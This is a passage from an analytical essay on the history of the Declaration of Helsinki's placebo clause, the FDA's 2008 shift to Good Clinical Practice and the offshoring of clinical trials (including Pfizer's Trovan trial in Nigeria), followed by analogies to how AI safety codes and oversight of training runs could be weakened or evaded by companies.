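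### The zidovudine trials

Later in 1994, researchers in the United States and France reported that the drug zidovudine (AZT) could stop many pregnant women with HIV from passing the virus to their babies. The women took it by mouth five times a day from as early as the fourteenth week of pregnancy and received it through a drip during labour. Their babies then took it for six weeks. 2 Minute Medicine's *Zidovudine reduces maternal infant HIV transmission* reports that 8% of babies in the zidovudine group had HIV, compared with 26% in the placebo group.

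This full course became standard care in the United States the same year. It cost about $800 and was too complicated for most developing countries, where most of the world's roughly 500,000 infected babies were born each year. Researchers therefore began testing shorter and cheaper courses in sub-Saharan Africa and Thailand, mostly against a placebo.

In September 1997 Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, attacked fifteen of these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Studdert and Brennan (1998) report in *Clinical trials in developing countries* that the US government had helped fund at least nine of them, other governments five, and the United Nations AIDS programme one. In two similar studies in the United States, every participant had access to zidovudine or related drugs.

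Lurie and Wolfe cited another study in Thailand as a model. It compared three short courses with something close to the full course and used no placebo. The ethics committee at the Harvard School of Public Health, where Studdert and Brennan worked, had considered and rejected a placebo version of that study. The committee thought the trial could achieve its main goals without a placebo, and had heard that the full course might soon be widely available in Thailand.

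In *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, the journal's executive editor, Marcia Angell, compared the arguments for the placebo trials with those for the Tuskegee syphilis study. In both cases, researchers pointed out that the participants would not have been treated anyway. Angell replied that the Declaration entitled a control group to the "best" treatment, not the local one. She warned that if researchers could substitute the local standard, they could run studies in poor countries that nobody would permit at home.

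The same issue contained a placebo-controlled trial of drugs to prevent tuberculosis in Ugandans with HIV. Angell's journal had a policy of refusing unethical research, and the editors argued at length before publishing this paper. Angell thought they could defend publishing it because, when the trial began, doctors did not know whether the drugs would work in people with HIV. The editors still disagreed, so the clause was hard to apply even for people who strongly supported it.

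Two AIDS researchers, David Ho and Catherine Wilfert, resigned from the journal's editorial board over the Tuskegee comparison. Ho wrote in Time that the studies were created "for Africans, by Africans". He argued that African scientists had chosen a design they could carry out and saw no use in a comparison with a treatment their countries could not afford or deliver. The Ugandan researcher Edward Mbidde called the criticism "ethical imperialism".

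The main American sponsors were the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Their directors, Harold Varmus and David Satcher, defended the trials in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries*. They emphasised that a placebo group would show definitively whether the drug was safe and effective in the places where doctors would use it. The sponsors also pointed out that host governments supported the trials, ethics committees in both countries had approved them and the women had consented. Critics doubted that all the women had understood what they were agreeing to.

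Critics compared the women in the placebo group with participants in an American trial, who were better off, while defenders compared them with neighbours who had not enrolled, who in the short term were no better off. Angell's reading fits the Declaration's wording better, because the clause makes no exception for local conditions. But refusing the trials would not by itself have given anyone the full course of treatment.

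### What the Thai trial found

The first answer came from a trial at two Bangkok hospitals, where Thai and American researchers enrolled 397 pregnant women with HIV between May 1996 and December 1997. Half received a placebo, and the rest took zidovudine twice a day from the thirty-sixth week and every three hours during labour. All the women received infant formula because breastfeeding can transmit the virus.

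*Short-course zidovudine for perinatal HIV-1 transmission in Bangkok, Thailand* (Shaffer, Chuachoowong and colleagues, 1999) estimated that a short course of zidovudine, which cost about $50 per woman, halved the risk of transmission, from 18.9% with the placebo to 9.4%. Tests found HIV in 18 babies in the zidovudine group and 37 in the placebo group.

When the preliminary Thai result came out in February 1998, the sponsors stopped giving placebos in a similar trial in Côte d'Ivoire and offered every woman there the short course. Researchers in Ethiopia had abandoned their placebo group the previous October. According to Studdert and Brennan, both critics and defenders of the trials believed the Thai result had proved them right.

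The defenders' best evidence comes from CDC's *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery to Prevent Perinatal HIV*. In 1993–94, 24.2% of untreated women at the trial's two hospitals passed HIV to their babies. The preliminary figure for the trial's placebo group was only 18.6%, and nobody could explain the difference. If the researchers had given every woman the short course and compared the result with the earlier figure, a useless drug could have appeared to help. Treatment Action Group's *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics and Pave Way for Prevention*, written by AIDS activists, also credited the placebo group with showing that the short course worked.

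That is a good argument against relying on old records, but the critics had proposed a comparison with the full course in women enrolled at the same time. Lurie and Wolfe (1999), in *Letter in Medical Journal of Australia on Perinatal HIV Transmission Prevention Trials*, denied that the placebo trials had been quicker. They argued that data from 1993 had already shown that most transmission happened in the last weeks of pregnancy and during delivery, so a course concentrated on those weeks was very likely to work. However, a health ministry with a few dollars to spend on each patient might have wanted stronger evidence.

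### Why a placebo trial needs fewer patients

Part of the case for placebos is arithmetic. Suppose researchers expect 20% of babies to have HIV without treatment and 10% with a new drug. They want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, which statisticians call 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The number of women they need in each group is roughly:

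n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two infection rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false finding, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The squared term is about 7.85, and the bracketed expression is 0.16 + 0.09, or 0.25. Dividing by the squared difference, 0.01, gives about 196 women in each group, or 392 in total. The Thai researchers planned for the same total, though they had assumed somewhat higher rates.

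Now suppose an existing drug already reduces the rate to 10%, and the researchers want to show that a cheaper one is no more than 3 percentage points worse. If the two drugs are in fact equally good, the formula becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

With p at 0.10 and the permitted difference d at 0.03, each group needs about 1,570 women, eight times as many as before. Most of the increase comes from dividing by the square of a much smaller d.

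The answer depends heavily on the permitted difference. If the researchers accepted a drug up to 5 points worse than the existing one, which would preserve at least half of the existing drug's benefit, they would need about 565 women in each group. That is still far more than 196, but a large hospital network might manage it. Critics of placebos can fairly object that setting a very small permitted difference makes a trial against the existing drug look impossible.

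A smaller trial does not always harm fewer people either. In this example, the placebo trial leads to about 20 more infections than if every woman had received the existing drug. The larger, active-controlled trial leads to no extra infections if the cheaper drug is just as good, but each percentage point by which the cheaper drug is worse adds about 16 infections among the 1,570 women who take it. If the gap exceeds about 1.4 points, the larger trial causes more infections than the placebo trial, unless someone monitoring the results stops it early.

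Emanuel and Miller made a similar calculation for an illness in which the standard drug helps 60% of patients and a placebo 30%. They calculated that each group would need 297 patients in a trial with an active control and 48 in a trial with a placebo. If the new drug helped only 53%, the active-controlled trial would leave 21 more patients without improvement than if everyone had received the standard drug, and the placebo trial would leave 18 more. But if the new drug worked as well as the standard one, the active-controlled trial would leave no additional patients without improvement, and the placebo trial would leave about 14.

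### Can an active control give a clear answer?

Robert Temple and Susan Ellenberg, who both worked at the FDA, defended placebo controls in two articles in 2000. As Emanuel and Miller summarise it, their main concern was whether anyone could interpret the result of an active-controlled trial. If patients on a new antidepressant do as well as patients on an old one, both drugs may have worked, or neither may have. Many depressed patients improve on a placebo, and drugs known to be effective sometimes fail to beat it in a trial. A placebo group shows whether the trial could have detected an effective drug, an ability that specialists call assay sensitivity.

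Opponents of placebo controls replied that doctors need to know whether a new drug is better than the usual treatment, which a comparison with a placebo doesn't show. They also held that a doctor's duty to the patient in the trial outweighs the value of the results to future patients.

Emanuel and Miller found both positions too absolute. An untreated headache or a few more weeks of baldness does no serious harm to someone who has agreed to it. But they also thought Temple and Ellenberg had set the limit on acceptable harm too loosely. In one place, the two FDA researchers allowed placebos if patients suffered no permanent harm, but in another they required that patients not be harmed at all. They also seemed to count suicide as the only relevant harm of untreated depression, ignoring lost jobs and broken relationships.

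Emanuel and Miller would permit a placebo only if there were compelling scientific reasons for it and the patients who received it were not substantially more likely to die, suffer serious harm or be in severe discomfort. They did not think saving money with a smaller trial was a good enough reason. They also wanted short placebo periods, close monitoring and rescue medicine. In a trial for stable angina, for example, patients at high risk of a heart attack would be excluded, and the others would have nitroglycerin for chest pain.

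Some trials avoid the problem by giving everyone the standard treatment and adding either the new drug or a placebo. The James Lind Library, which documents the history of fair tests of treatments, cites HIV trials of this kind. It argues that the ethical question is whether researchers withhold an effective treatment, and that a placebo can distract from that question. This design suits some illnesses, but it could not have answered the question in Bangkok, where researchers wanted a cheaper replacement for the full course.

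Temple and Ellenberg accepted that placebos were unethical if withholding treatment might endanger life or cause serious illness. Assay sensitivity alone therefore could not justify the zidovudine trials, and their sponsors also needed to argue that the women would not have received treatment anyway. The WMA's clause had to address both that argument and the much milder case of the headache pill.

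### How the WMA reworded the clause

In August 2000, while the WMA was revising the Declaration, the *British Medical Journal* published *Declaration of Helsinki should be strengthened* (Rothman, Michels and Baum, 2000). In it Rothman and Michels reported that the FDA was pressing the WMA to give researchers more freedom. Michael Baum, a London surgeon, answered that their position was absolutist and hostile to science.

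The WMA sided with Rothman and Michels that October. It also extended the clause to preventive treatments, which earlier versions had not mentioned and which the zidovudine trials had tested. According to Public Citizen, the drug industry and its allies in the US government had tried and failed to get the local standard of care into the text. Public Citizen was campaigning against them, so its account is partisan, but the FDA did openly oppose the result.

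The ban lasted two years. In the comparison of versions below, the wording up to 2013 comes from *Ethical principles and placebo-controlled trials* and the 2024 changes come from Reiter (2024).

| Version | When researchers may use a placebo despite a proven treatment | Limit on harm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Never | None needed | Clear ban |
| 2002 note | If scientific reasons make it necessary, or if the condition is minor | Applies only to minor conditions | Much weaker |
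| 2008 | If scientific reasons make it necessary | No risk of serious or irreversible harm | Clearer, and stricter than 2002 |
| 2013 | As in 2008, and the same for any treatment less effective than the best | No additional risk of such harm from missing the best treatment | Clearer, slightly broader |
| 2024 | As in 2013, but for any treatment "other than" the best | As in 2013 | Almost none |

The 2002 note joined its two exceptions with "or". A researcher with "compelling and scientifically sound methodological reasons" could therefore give a placebo to someone with a serious disease without meeting the limit on harm in the other exception. Public Citizen attributed the note largely to objections from the FDA.

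In 2008 the WMA replaced "or" with "and", so researchers needed both a scientific reason for using a placebo and an assurance that patients would not come to serious or irreversible harm. This resembled Emanuel and Miller's compromise. It is harder to tell who pressed for the change, but it suited the Americans. In the survey reported in *Ethical principles and placebo-controlled trials*, the US regulator commented that the 2000 version had "essentially banned placebo controls" where any treatment existed, and that the 2008 version had "largely repaired" this.

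The later changes were smaller. The 2008 text required that patients face no risk of serious harm, which hardly any trial could guarantee. In 2013 the WMA narrowed this to no additional risk of serious harm from not receiving the best treatment. The 2024 wording also covers comparisons with a treatment that has not been tested against the best one.

The rule is now weaker than it was in 2000 but clearer than it was in 2002. People who wanted a ban still have grounds to complain. Howick (2017), in *Unethical placebo controls*, objects that a doctor can still enrol a depressed patient in a placebo-controlled trial even though effective treatments for depression exist.

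The new wording also did not settle how to apply the clause. Between 2012 and 2014 Michels, who had helped to start the dispute, and Skierka sent the survey to 93 drug regulators, and 32 completed it. Nine, seven of them in Africa, always required standard treatment for the control group. Twenty required placebos in some circumstances. The regulators of Israel, Senegal, Uganda and the United Kingdom read the 2008 clause as allowing a placebo if an effective treatment existed but was not available locally. The sponsors had made the same argument in 1997, although the harm at stake was HIV infection, which is plainly serious and irreversible.

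### How the FDA used the Declaration

The FDA required compliance with the Declaration only for foreign trials run without an investigational new drug application, or IND. An IND brings a trial under the FDA's own rules. A company must file one before testing an unapproved drug on people in the United States, but filing is optional for foreign trials. FDA Law Blog's *Fighting Back Against “The Constant Gardener” Perception* (2008) dates ethical conditions on foreign trials without an IND to 1975 and reports the FDA's estimate that such trials made up about 15% of foreign trials of drugs meant for its approval.

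For those trials, the old regulation reproduced the Declaration's 1989 text in full. Researchers had to follow either that text or the laws of the country where they worked, whichever protected participants more. Otherwise, the company could not use the trial to support its application. In 2001, after the WMA tightened the placebo clause, the FDA announced that its rule still referred to the 1989 version.

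Yet the 1989 version also assured every patient of the best proven treatment. Read literally, it was about as strict as the 2000 text, and the FDA had tolerated it while accepting placebo-controlled trials. The US regulator told Skierka and Michels that the Declaration had been "reasonably ok" on placebos before 2000. The FDA could tolerate an ambiguous prohibition, but not one that clearly condemned a method it relied on.

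### Why the FDA dropped it

On 10 June 2004 the FDA proposed to remove the Declaration from its regulation and require Good Clinical Practice (GCP) instead. GCP is a standard for designing, running, monitoring and reporting trials so that data are credible and participants are protected. The best-known version, ICH E6, comes from an international body in which drug regulators and industry write common guidelines. The FDA received 32 comments and answered them in its final rule, *Human Subject Protection* (2008), which took effect on 27 October 2008.

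One of the FDA's reasons was that the WMA could change the Declaration without the agency's agreement, and each revision made it less clear to companies what they had to follow. Updating the regulation every time would be a burden, and impossible if a new version conflicted with US law. Lurie and Wolfe's *Letter Urging FDA Not to Undermine the Declaration of Helsinki*, written for Public Citizen, answered that the FDA had already solved this problem in 2001 by keeping to the 1989 text. It added that the industry and regulators could change the GCP guideline too.

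The FDA also objected to the substance of the 2000 version. US law requires it to judge drugs on "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and it considered the placebo clause a different standard. It also objected to a paragraph promising participants the best treatment after the trial, which it regarded as a matter of health policy outside its responsibilities. Lurie and Wolfe thought these disagreements were the FDA's real motive and that its other reasons were a pretext. But the FDA had stated the disagreements openly, although it refused to debate the placebo clause as part of the rule change.

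The FDA's third reason was that GCP is more detailed. The Declaration condemns badly designed trials but gives little guidance on how to run a good one. GCP sets out who is responsible for monitoring a trial and reporting harmful side effects. Critics agreed that this detail would improve the data but asked why companies could not follow both documents. The FDA replied that GCP already protected participants, so a reference to the Declaration would add nothing. This was the FDA's least convincing answer, because the agency had just objected to two protections in the Declaration that GCP did not contain.

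Commenters also disagreed about who should write the rules. The WMA then had 82 national medical associations as members, including many from poor countries. Lurie and Wolfe counted only six parties behind ICH E6: the regulators and the drug industries of the United States, the European Union and Japan. The FDA replied that these parties represented 27 countries and that anyone could comment on drafts. But a chance to comment gives less influence than the vote each WMA member has.

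### What Good Clinical Practice lacks

The biggest omission from the FDA's definition is a rule about what treatment the control group must receive. It requires a trial to protect participants' "rights, safety, and well-being" and to have their consent and an independent ethics committee's approval. A committee could approve a placebo for patients with a treatable illness without breaking any specific provision. Neither the definition nor ICH E6, as the critics described it, guaranteed that participants would receive the drug after the trial if it proved successful.

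Critics pointed out that ICH E6 also did not cover conflicts of interest or the duty to publish results. The FDA answered that its own regulations covered researchers' financial interests, and it cited the 2007 law on trial registration and results. American law therefore filled part of the gap for trials submitted to the FDA, but a researcher elsewhere who followed only the guideline would not have had those duties.

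The new rule also removed the reference to more protective local laws. Lurie and Wolfe feared that the FDA could now accept data from trials that had broken the host country's laws. The FDA replied that host countries could enforce their own laws. Enforcement is harder for a small health ministry facing a large company, and more companies were moving trials to countries with small health ministries.

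In other respects GCP was easier to enforce than the 1989 Declaration, which made broader ethical demands but gave an inspector much less to check. Under GCP, a company had to name the ethics committee, summarise its decision and describe how researchers obtained consent, what they paid participants and how the company monitored the trial. It had to keep its records for two years after the FDA's decision, and the FDA had to be able to check the data on site if necessary. The FDA could waive any of these requirements, but an inspector could at least check whether the documents existed.

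The Declaration kept some role in American practice. Under the first principle of ICH E6, researchers should follow "the ethical principles that have their origin in the Declaration of Helsinki". A company can comply with that wording without following any particular version, so the WMA can no longer change what the FDA requires by revising the Declaration.

The WMA adopted its more permissive placebo clause in October 2008, the same month the FDA's new rule took effect. By then the FDA had a standard that it controlled, and it did not return to the Declaration, as it could have done if the placebo clause had been the only obstacle.

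One commenter had warned that other countries would follow the FDA's example. A few years later, Skierka and Michels found little sign that they had. Of their 32 respondents, 30 described the Declaration as relevant to their work and 22 referred to the latest version. Regulators who cared about the Declaration may have been more likely to reply, and a regulator can call a document relevant without enforcing it. Still, the WMA kept its other adopters after losing a powerful one. It is much harder to establish whether participants in foreign trials fared worse after 2008, and neither the FDA nor its critics offered measurements to support their predictions.

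### An AI rule that would meet the same pressure

If a code forbids something a powerful adopter wants, the code may be rewritten or the adopter may drop it. In AI, this could happen to a rule that agents may not start training runs without a person's approval. Suppose an association of AI engineers adopts the rule and a government agrees to buy AI services only from companies that comply. The government could enforce the rule because companies want its contracts. But it would also want its suppliers to advance quickly, especially if it believed that a rival country was letting agents work unsupervised.

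Companies would object, with some reason, that safety research can involve thousands of short training runs. The association might respond with a note that permits unsupervised runs for compelling technical reasons. The rule would still restrain the riskiest work if the note also required that the run pose no serious danger. But if a run had to meet only one of these conditions, as in the WMA's 2002 note, a company could justify almost any run on technical grounds.

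The government could also keep to an early edition of the code after the association had tightened it, or replace the code with a record-keeping standard that required companies to log their training runs, report accidents and admit inspectors. This standard would help investigators and might catch careless developers, but agents could still start runs without anyone's approval.

Persuading several independent bodies to adopt an AI code, such as insurers, cloud providers and more than one government, would protect it better than vague wording. Vague wording might keep the government's support, as the 1989 Declaration kept the FDA's, but each company would then interpret the rule in its own favour. The Declaration survived the FDA's departure because journals, ethics committees and other regulators still used it. An AI code that relied on one government's contracts, or on one law that cited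 it, could lose all its force through a single rule change.

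## Moving research to countries with weaker rules

When the FDA dropped the Declaration of Helsinki in 2008, drug companies already ran much of their research outside the United States. Offshoring, or moving research to a country with weaker rules, lower costs or less oversight, threatens any professional code because a company that dislikes a strict ethics committee can look for a more lenient one. Researchers can count how often companies go abroad more easily than they can establish why.

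### How much drug research happens abroad

The most detailed count is in *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS). It covers drugs and biologics (which include vaccines) that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008. Of the 121 applications with known trial locations, 97 (80%) contained foreign data, and ten contained only foreign data. About 78% of all participants were abroad. That share falls to about 69% without one Swedish trial with almost 83,000 participants, and for drugs alone it was 57%.

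The FDA inspected 45 of the 6,485 foreign sites (0.7%) and 102 of the 5,459 domestic ones (1.9%). It inspected no sites in 52 of the 72 countries involved, including Peru, where 13,628 people had taken part in trials.

However, 60% of the foreign sites were in Western Europe, and the countries without an FDA inspection included Denmark and Norway. A trial in Copenhagen counted as foreign and uninspected but still had to satisfy Danish law and a Danish ethics committee. Central and South America are more concerning. The region had 7% of the foreign sites but 26% of the foreign participants, so sites there enrolled far more people on average.

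China has since become a major host of clinical trials. Verst (2026), testifying to Congress for the research company IQVIA, reported that China overtook the United States in 2021 in Phase I trials, small early studies that mainly test a drug's safety. In 2025 China had 31% of Phase I starts and the United States 27%. A former FDA commissioner put China's lead at four to one, according to a briefing by the law firm Cooley, *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), but that ratio is hard to reconcile with IQVIA's figures. The United States still leads in the later, larger phases, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026). Western Europe remained the most-used region in 2025, with a 27% share, though IQVIA Institute (2026) found that its use had fallen by 17% since 2019.

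The FDA conducts few of its inspections in China, even though trials have moved there. *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation* (Bollyky, 2026) cites a count of 2,732 FDA inspections between January 2016 and July 2023, of which 93% took place in the United States and only 20 in China. Totals vary with the period and the method, and *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025) reports 2,836 for 2017 to 2023. The share of inspections conducted abroad is hard to calculate for more recent years, because the FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* combines foreign and domestic visits in its total of 609 inspections of trial doctors. It lists the year's 86 inspections of ethics committees as domestic. A company that relies on a weak committee abroad therefore has little reason to expect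 the FDA to inspect that committee.

### Why companies go abroad

Cost and speed are the best-documented reasons for moving research abroad. Bollyky reports that early trials in China run three to five times faster than American ones, at a third to half of the cost. According to Cooley, companies wait an average of about 380 days in the United States and 220 in China between first requesting advice and getting permission to start. Companies also move to find patients. A specialised Chinese hospital can enrol hundreds of people at one site, many of whom have never taken another drug for their illness.

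Lighter oversight is harder to isolate as a motive, because a fast approval may come from an efficient regulator or a careless one, and no company will admit to preferring a careless regulator. *Human Rights and the Regulation of Transnational Clinical Trials* (Pierik, 2015) lists reduced government scrutiny among the attractions. *Setting a Minimum Standard of Care in Clinical Trials* (Marouf and Esplin, 2015) adds that sponsors who work in poor countries are extremely unlikely to face legal consequences. Both arguments are plausible, but neither article measures how much weaker scrutiny or lower legal risk influences a company's choice.

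*Current globalization of drug interventional clinical trials* (Jeong, Sohn and colleagues, 2017) compared the 30 countries that hosted the most trials from 2011 to 2013. Countries with higher health spending, more economic freedom and stronger patent protection hosted more trials. Together with an index of human capital, these factors accounted for about 64% of the variation. This pattern does not suggest that trials were moving to the least regulated countries, but the comparison left out countries with few trials and did not directly measure how well ethics committees worked.

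India comes closest to a natural experiment. The number of trials there grew after 2005, when India became fully bound by international patent rules. Reports then emerged that researchers had enrolled people without proper consent. In 2013 the Supreme Court briefly halted new approvals, and the government required ethics committees to register and researchers to record consent discussions on video. Marouf and Esplin report that trials fell by 93% and argue that the work moves to another poor country with weak rules.

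The timing doesn't fully support Marouf and Esplin's claim that India's new rules drove trials abroad. Paramasivan, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *What empirical research has been undertaken on the ethics of clinical research*, date the peak in Indian trials to 2010, three years before the rules, although sponsors may have been reacting to the scandals that led to the rules. *Across Time*, a history of Indian trials, attributes the fall after 2013 mainly to sponsors waiting to learn what the unclear new requirements meant. Showing that trials moved abroad would require finding the same companies running similar studies elsewhere, and Marouf and Esplin offer no such evidence.

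China attracted trials partly by tightening its rules. According to Bollyky, the government cracked down on falsified data and adopted the international Good Clinical Practice (GCP) guidelines, while cutting approval times from years to weeks. *From Free Rider to Innovator* (Barwick, Xia and Xia, 2026) attributes 43% of the growth in China's cancer trials to an insurance reform that gave companies many more paying patients. Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, reports in a brief on the study that Chinese companies accounted for 88% of the increase after 2015. Most of these companies were testing their own drugs at home and had no foreign rules to escape. American companies that begin testing abroad go to Australia more often than to China, according to Verst.

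Bollyky nonetheless thinks China's system protects patients too little. BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge* quotes a senior FDA official who mentioned a "perception or reality" that companies could cut corners by leaving the United States. Lax oversight probably explains only a small part of why trials move, but it can do great harm in an individual trial.

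### Pfizer's Trovan trial in Nigeria

In early 1996 northern Nigeria suffered one of the worst meningitis epidemics on record, with about 110,000 cases and nearly 12,000 deaths. Pfizer was developing the antibiotic trovafloxacin (Trovan) and wanted to test it on children with meningitis, who are hard to find in large numbers in the United States. Within weeks it sent a team to the Infectious Diseases Hospital in Kano, where the charity Médecins Sans Frontières was already treating patients for free with an established drug.

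Pfizer enrolled 200 children and gave half of them Trovan and half ceftriaxone, a standard treatment in rich countries. Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the ceftriaxone group. Others survived with deafness, blindness, paralysis or brain damage, though meningitis itself often causes these. The combined death rate of 5.5% was about half that of the epidemic as a whole, and Pfizer argued that the trial had saved lives. The comparison is weak, because children who reached a hospital and could join a trial were more likely to survive than those who did not.

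So the deaths alone can't show that Trovan harmed anyone. The stronger complaints were about how Pfizer ran the trial. Families said nobody had told them that the drug was experimental or that they could have the charity's treatment instead. Pfizer replied that local nurses had explained the study and obtained spoken consent. The families' lawyers also accused the company of lowering the dose of ceftriaxone to make Trovan look better. Pfizer said the dose was sufficient.

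The ethics approval was also in dispute. Pfizer had a letter approving the trial, dated 28 March 1996, from the ethics committee of a Kano teaching hospital. After the *Washington Post* exposed the study in December 2000, the hospital's director said the hospital had no ethics committee in March 1996. The lead Nigerian doctor on the trial said his office had written the letter about a year later and backdated it. Pfizer still insisted it had acted with the Nigerian government's knowledge.

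A Nigerian government panel concluded in 2001 that the trial was illegal and had violated the Declaration of Helsinki. The government did not release the panel's report, but the *Washington Post* obtained a copy in 2006 and made it public. Families had meanwhile sued in New York. In January 2009 a federal appeals court let their case proceed, ruling that international law prohibits medical experiments on people without their consent. The judges cited the Declaration, along with the Nuremberg Code and a human rights treaty, as evidence that countries generally accept this rule.

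Pfizer settled with Kano State that July for $75 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The agreement set aside up to $35 million for participants, $30 million for health projects and $10 million for legal costs. In August 2011, fifteen years after the trial, the first four families received $175,000 each. The Declaration helped the families in court, but nobody in Kano had used it to stop the trial or even to check that the ethics committee existed.

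### The Surfaxin trial

In 2001 a protest came early enough to change a trial. Discovery Laboratories, a small American company, had developed Surfaxin to prevent and treat respiratory distress syndrome, a common cause of death in premature babies. These babies lack surfactant, a substance that keeps the lungs open. Doctors in rich countries had been giving them replacement surfactants for about a decade.

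According to Pierik, the company wanted to sell Surfaxin in the United States but test it in Mexico, Bolivia, Peru and Ecuador. About 650 babies would have had a tube put down the windpipe, and half would have received only air through it. Some 325 babies would therefore have gone without a treatment known to save lives.

The argument for the trial resembled the defence of the placebo-controlled HIV trials. Many babies at the chosen hospitals would not have received surfactant anyway, and the company would provide ventilators and other care they might otherwise have lacked. A baby in the placebo group could therefore have been better off than one outside the trial. But the HIV researchers were looking for a treatment poor countries could afford, while Discovery was developing a product mainly for rich ones. The company also planned to compare Surfaxin with an existing surfactant in Europe,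 so it evidently thought a trial without a placebo was worth running.

Public Citizen publicised the plan in February 2001 and urged the US government to stop it. The company dropped the placebo group and ran a trial in which about 1,300 very premature babies in Latin America and Eastern Europe all received either Surfaxin or one of two established surfactants. After 24 hours, 39% of the babies on Surfaxin had respiratory distress syndrome, compared with 47% of those on an older synthetic product. The FDA approved Surfaxin in 2012, after long delays related largely to manufacturing.

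The redesigned trial needed twice as many babies, but it produced a clear answer because Surfaxin beat an existing drug instead of just matching it. The company couldn't have counted on that result. The critics also had two practical advantages that the families in Kano lacked: the critics learned of the plan before the trial began, and the company still needed approval from an American regulator that was open to public pressure.

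### How the Declaration follows researchers abroad

The Declaration is meant to take priority over weaker local law, and it requires ethics committees in both the sponsoring and host countries to approve research done abroad. For the Kano trial, an American committee could have asked how Pfizer would obtain consent and confirmed that the Nigerian committee existed. Marouf and Esplin cite an estimate that nearly half of trials in developing countries get no ethics review. For those trials, a committee in the sponsoring country might provide the only review.

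Two other provisions discourage companies from using poor patients to test drugs for rich ones. Researchers may study a particularly vulnerable community only if the work responds to its health needs and the community stands to benefit. Before a trial starts, sponsors must arrange to provide a successful treatment afterwards to participants who still need it, unless an ethics committee approves an exception.

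The old dispute over whether the "best proven" treatment means the best anywhere or the best available locally also matters, because the local reading gives a company a reason to move a placebo trial to a poor country. Pierik reads the later versions as clearly adopting the worldwide standard, but Marouf and Esplin, writing in the same year, find that the text specifies neither standard. As long as scholars disagree, a sponsor can choose the reading that suits it.

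### Why companies can't escape completely

A drug company that moves its trial abroad usually still wants to sell the drug in the United States, the world's most profitable market. Pierik concludes that trying to get around American requirements would be irrational for the company. Under the 2008 rule, the FDA can reject foreign data if the trial did not follow GCP or if inspectors cannot check the data on site.

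The FDA has recently put more emphasis on this power. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reaffirms GCP Standards Amid Growing Concerns Over Foreign Clinical Trial Data* (2026) reports that in September 2026 four senior officials announced more foreign inspections, including of Phase I trials, and warned that the agency might refuse data from sites it could not enter. The agency doesn't reject foreign data automatically. Another law firm's briefing, Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026), describes a drug that the FDA approved in April 2025 after inspecting three investigators from a trial conducted entirely in China. But according to Bollyky, an FDA advisory committee has rejected the use of data from China alone to support an application.

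The threat works best for large, late trials, whose results a company must submit, and is weaker early in development. A company can give a new drug to people abroad without telling the FDA, abandon it if it harms them, and apply only if the results are good. Bollyky points out that the FDA learns of such trials only when a company submits the data, which is too late to undo any harm.

The FDA also has no leverage over a company that never plans to sell in the United States. This matters more than it did when few other countries could pay for expensive new drugs, because China's insurance reform has given Chinese companies a large market at home. Regulators that refuse data cannot keep the results out of medical journals either. *Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature*, a study of drugs that the EU had not authorised, identified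 several published papers that needed correcting because of inspectors' findings.

### What an AI company can move

An AI company could move some of its work faster than any drug company can. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes. Over a connection of ten gigabits per second, the company could copy it to another continent in under half an hour. Researchers can usually find a job abroad if they can get a visa and their own government lets them leave. They may not need to travel, because an engineer can start a training run on rented computers in another country.

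Companies already send data work abroad. In January 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had used a contractor in Kenya whose workers earned less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that software could learn to filter them out. These workers are probably the closest equivalent in AI to trial participants in poor countries, and the Declaration's rule that research must be reviewed in both countries would suit their case fairly well.

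Large data centres are much harder to move. The biggest need hundreds of megawatts of power, as much as a city uses, along with cooling, power lines and buildings. The United States also restricts where the most advanced chips can be sent. A company therefore could not quickly move its largest data centre abroad to escape a strict new rule on training runs.

An AI company could build its next data centre in another country. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a very large one in Abu Dhabi. They were attracted by power and investment, and there is no sign that they wanted to avoid safety rules. Still, a country with cheap energy and plenty of money can evidently attract frontier computing. The chips need American export permission, which the United States could make conditional on how the operator uses them.

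Chinese companies have used foreign data centres to get around American export rules, which limited which chips they could buy for use in China but generally did not stop them renting the same chips abroad. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia carrying 60 hard drives of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there with advanced Nvidia chips, and they planned to bring the finished model home. That November the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia. Companies could evade a safety rule in the same way if it covered only domestic data centres.

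### Threats to leave

AI companies have threatened to leave a market or kept a product out of it more often than they have moved their research. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. In July 2024 Meta decided not to release in the EU its next models that handled both images and text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its main dispute there was over using personal data for training.

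A similar argument arose in California in 2024 over a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever its head office was. Like the FDA, Wiener was relying on companies still wanting their customers after moving their work elsewhere. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody found out whether companies would have left.

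At least one company, the Chinese AI agent start-up Manus, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, after the US Treasury began asking about an American firm's investment in it. The move was also expected to give it easier access to foreign customers and chips. There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its training to escape a safety rule. But there have been few strict safety rules to escape, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of what companies would do if a code seriously delayed their work.

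### Could a country refuse a model?

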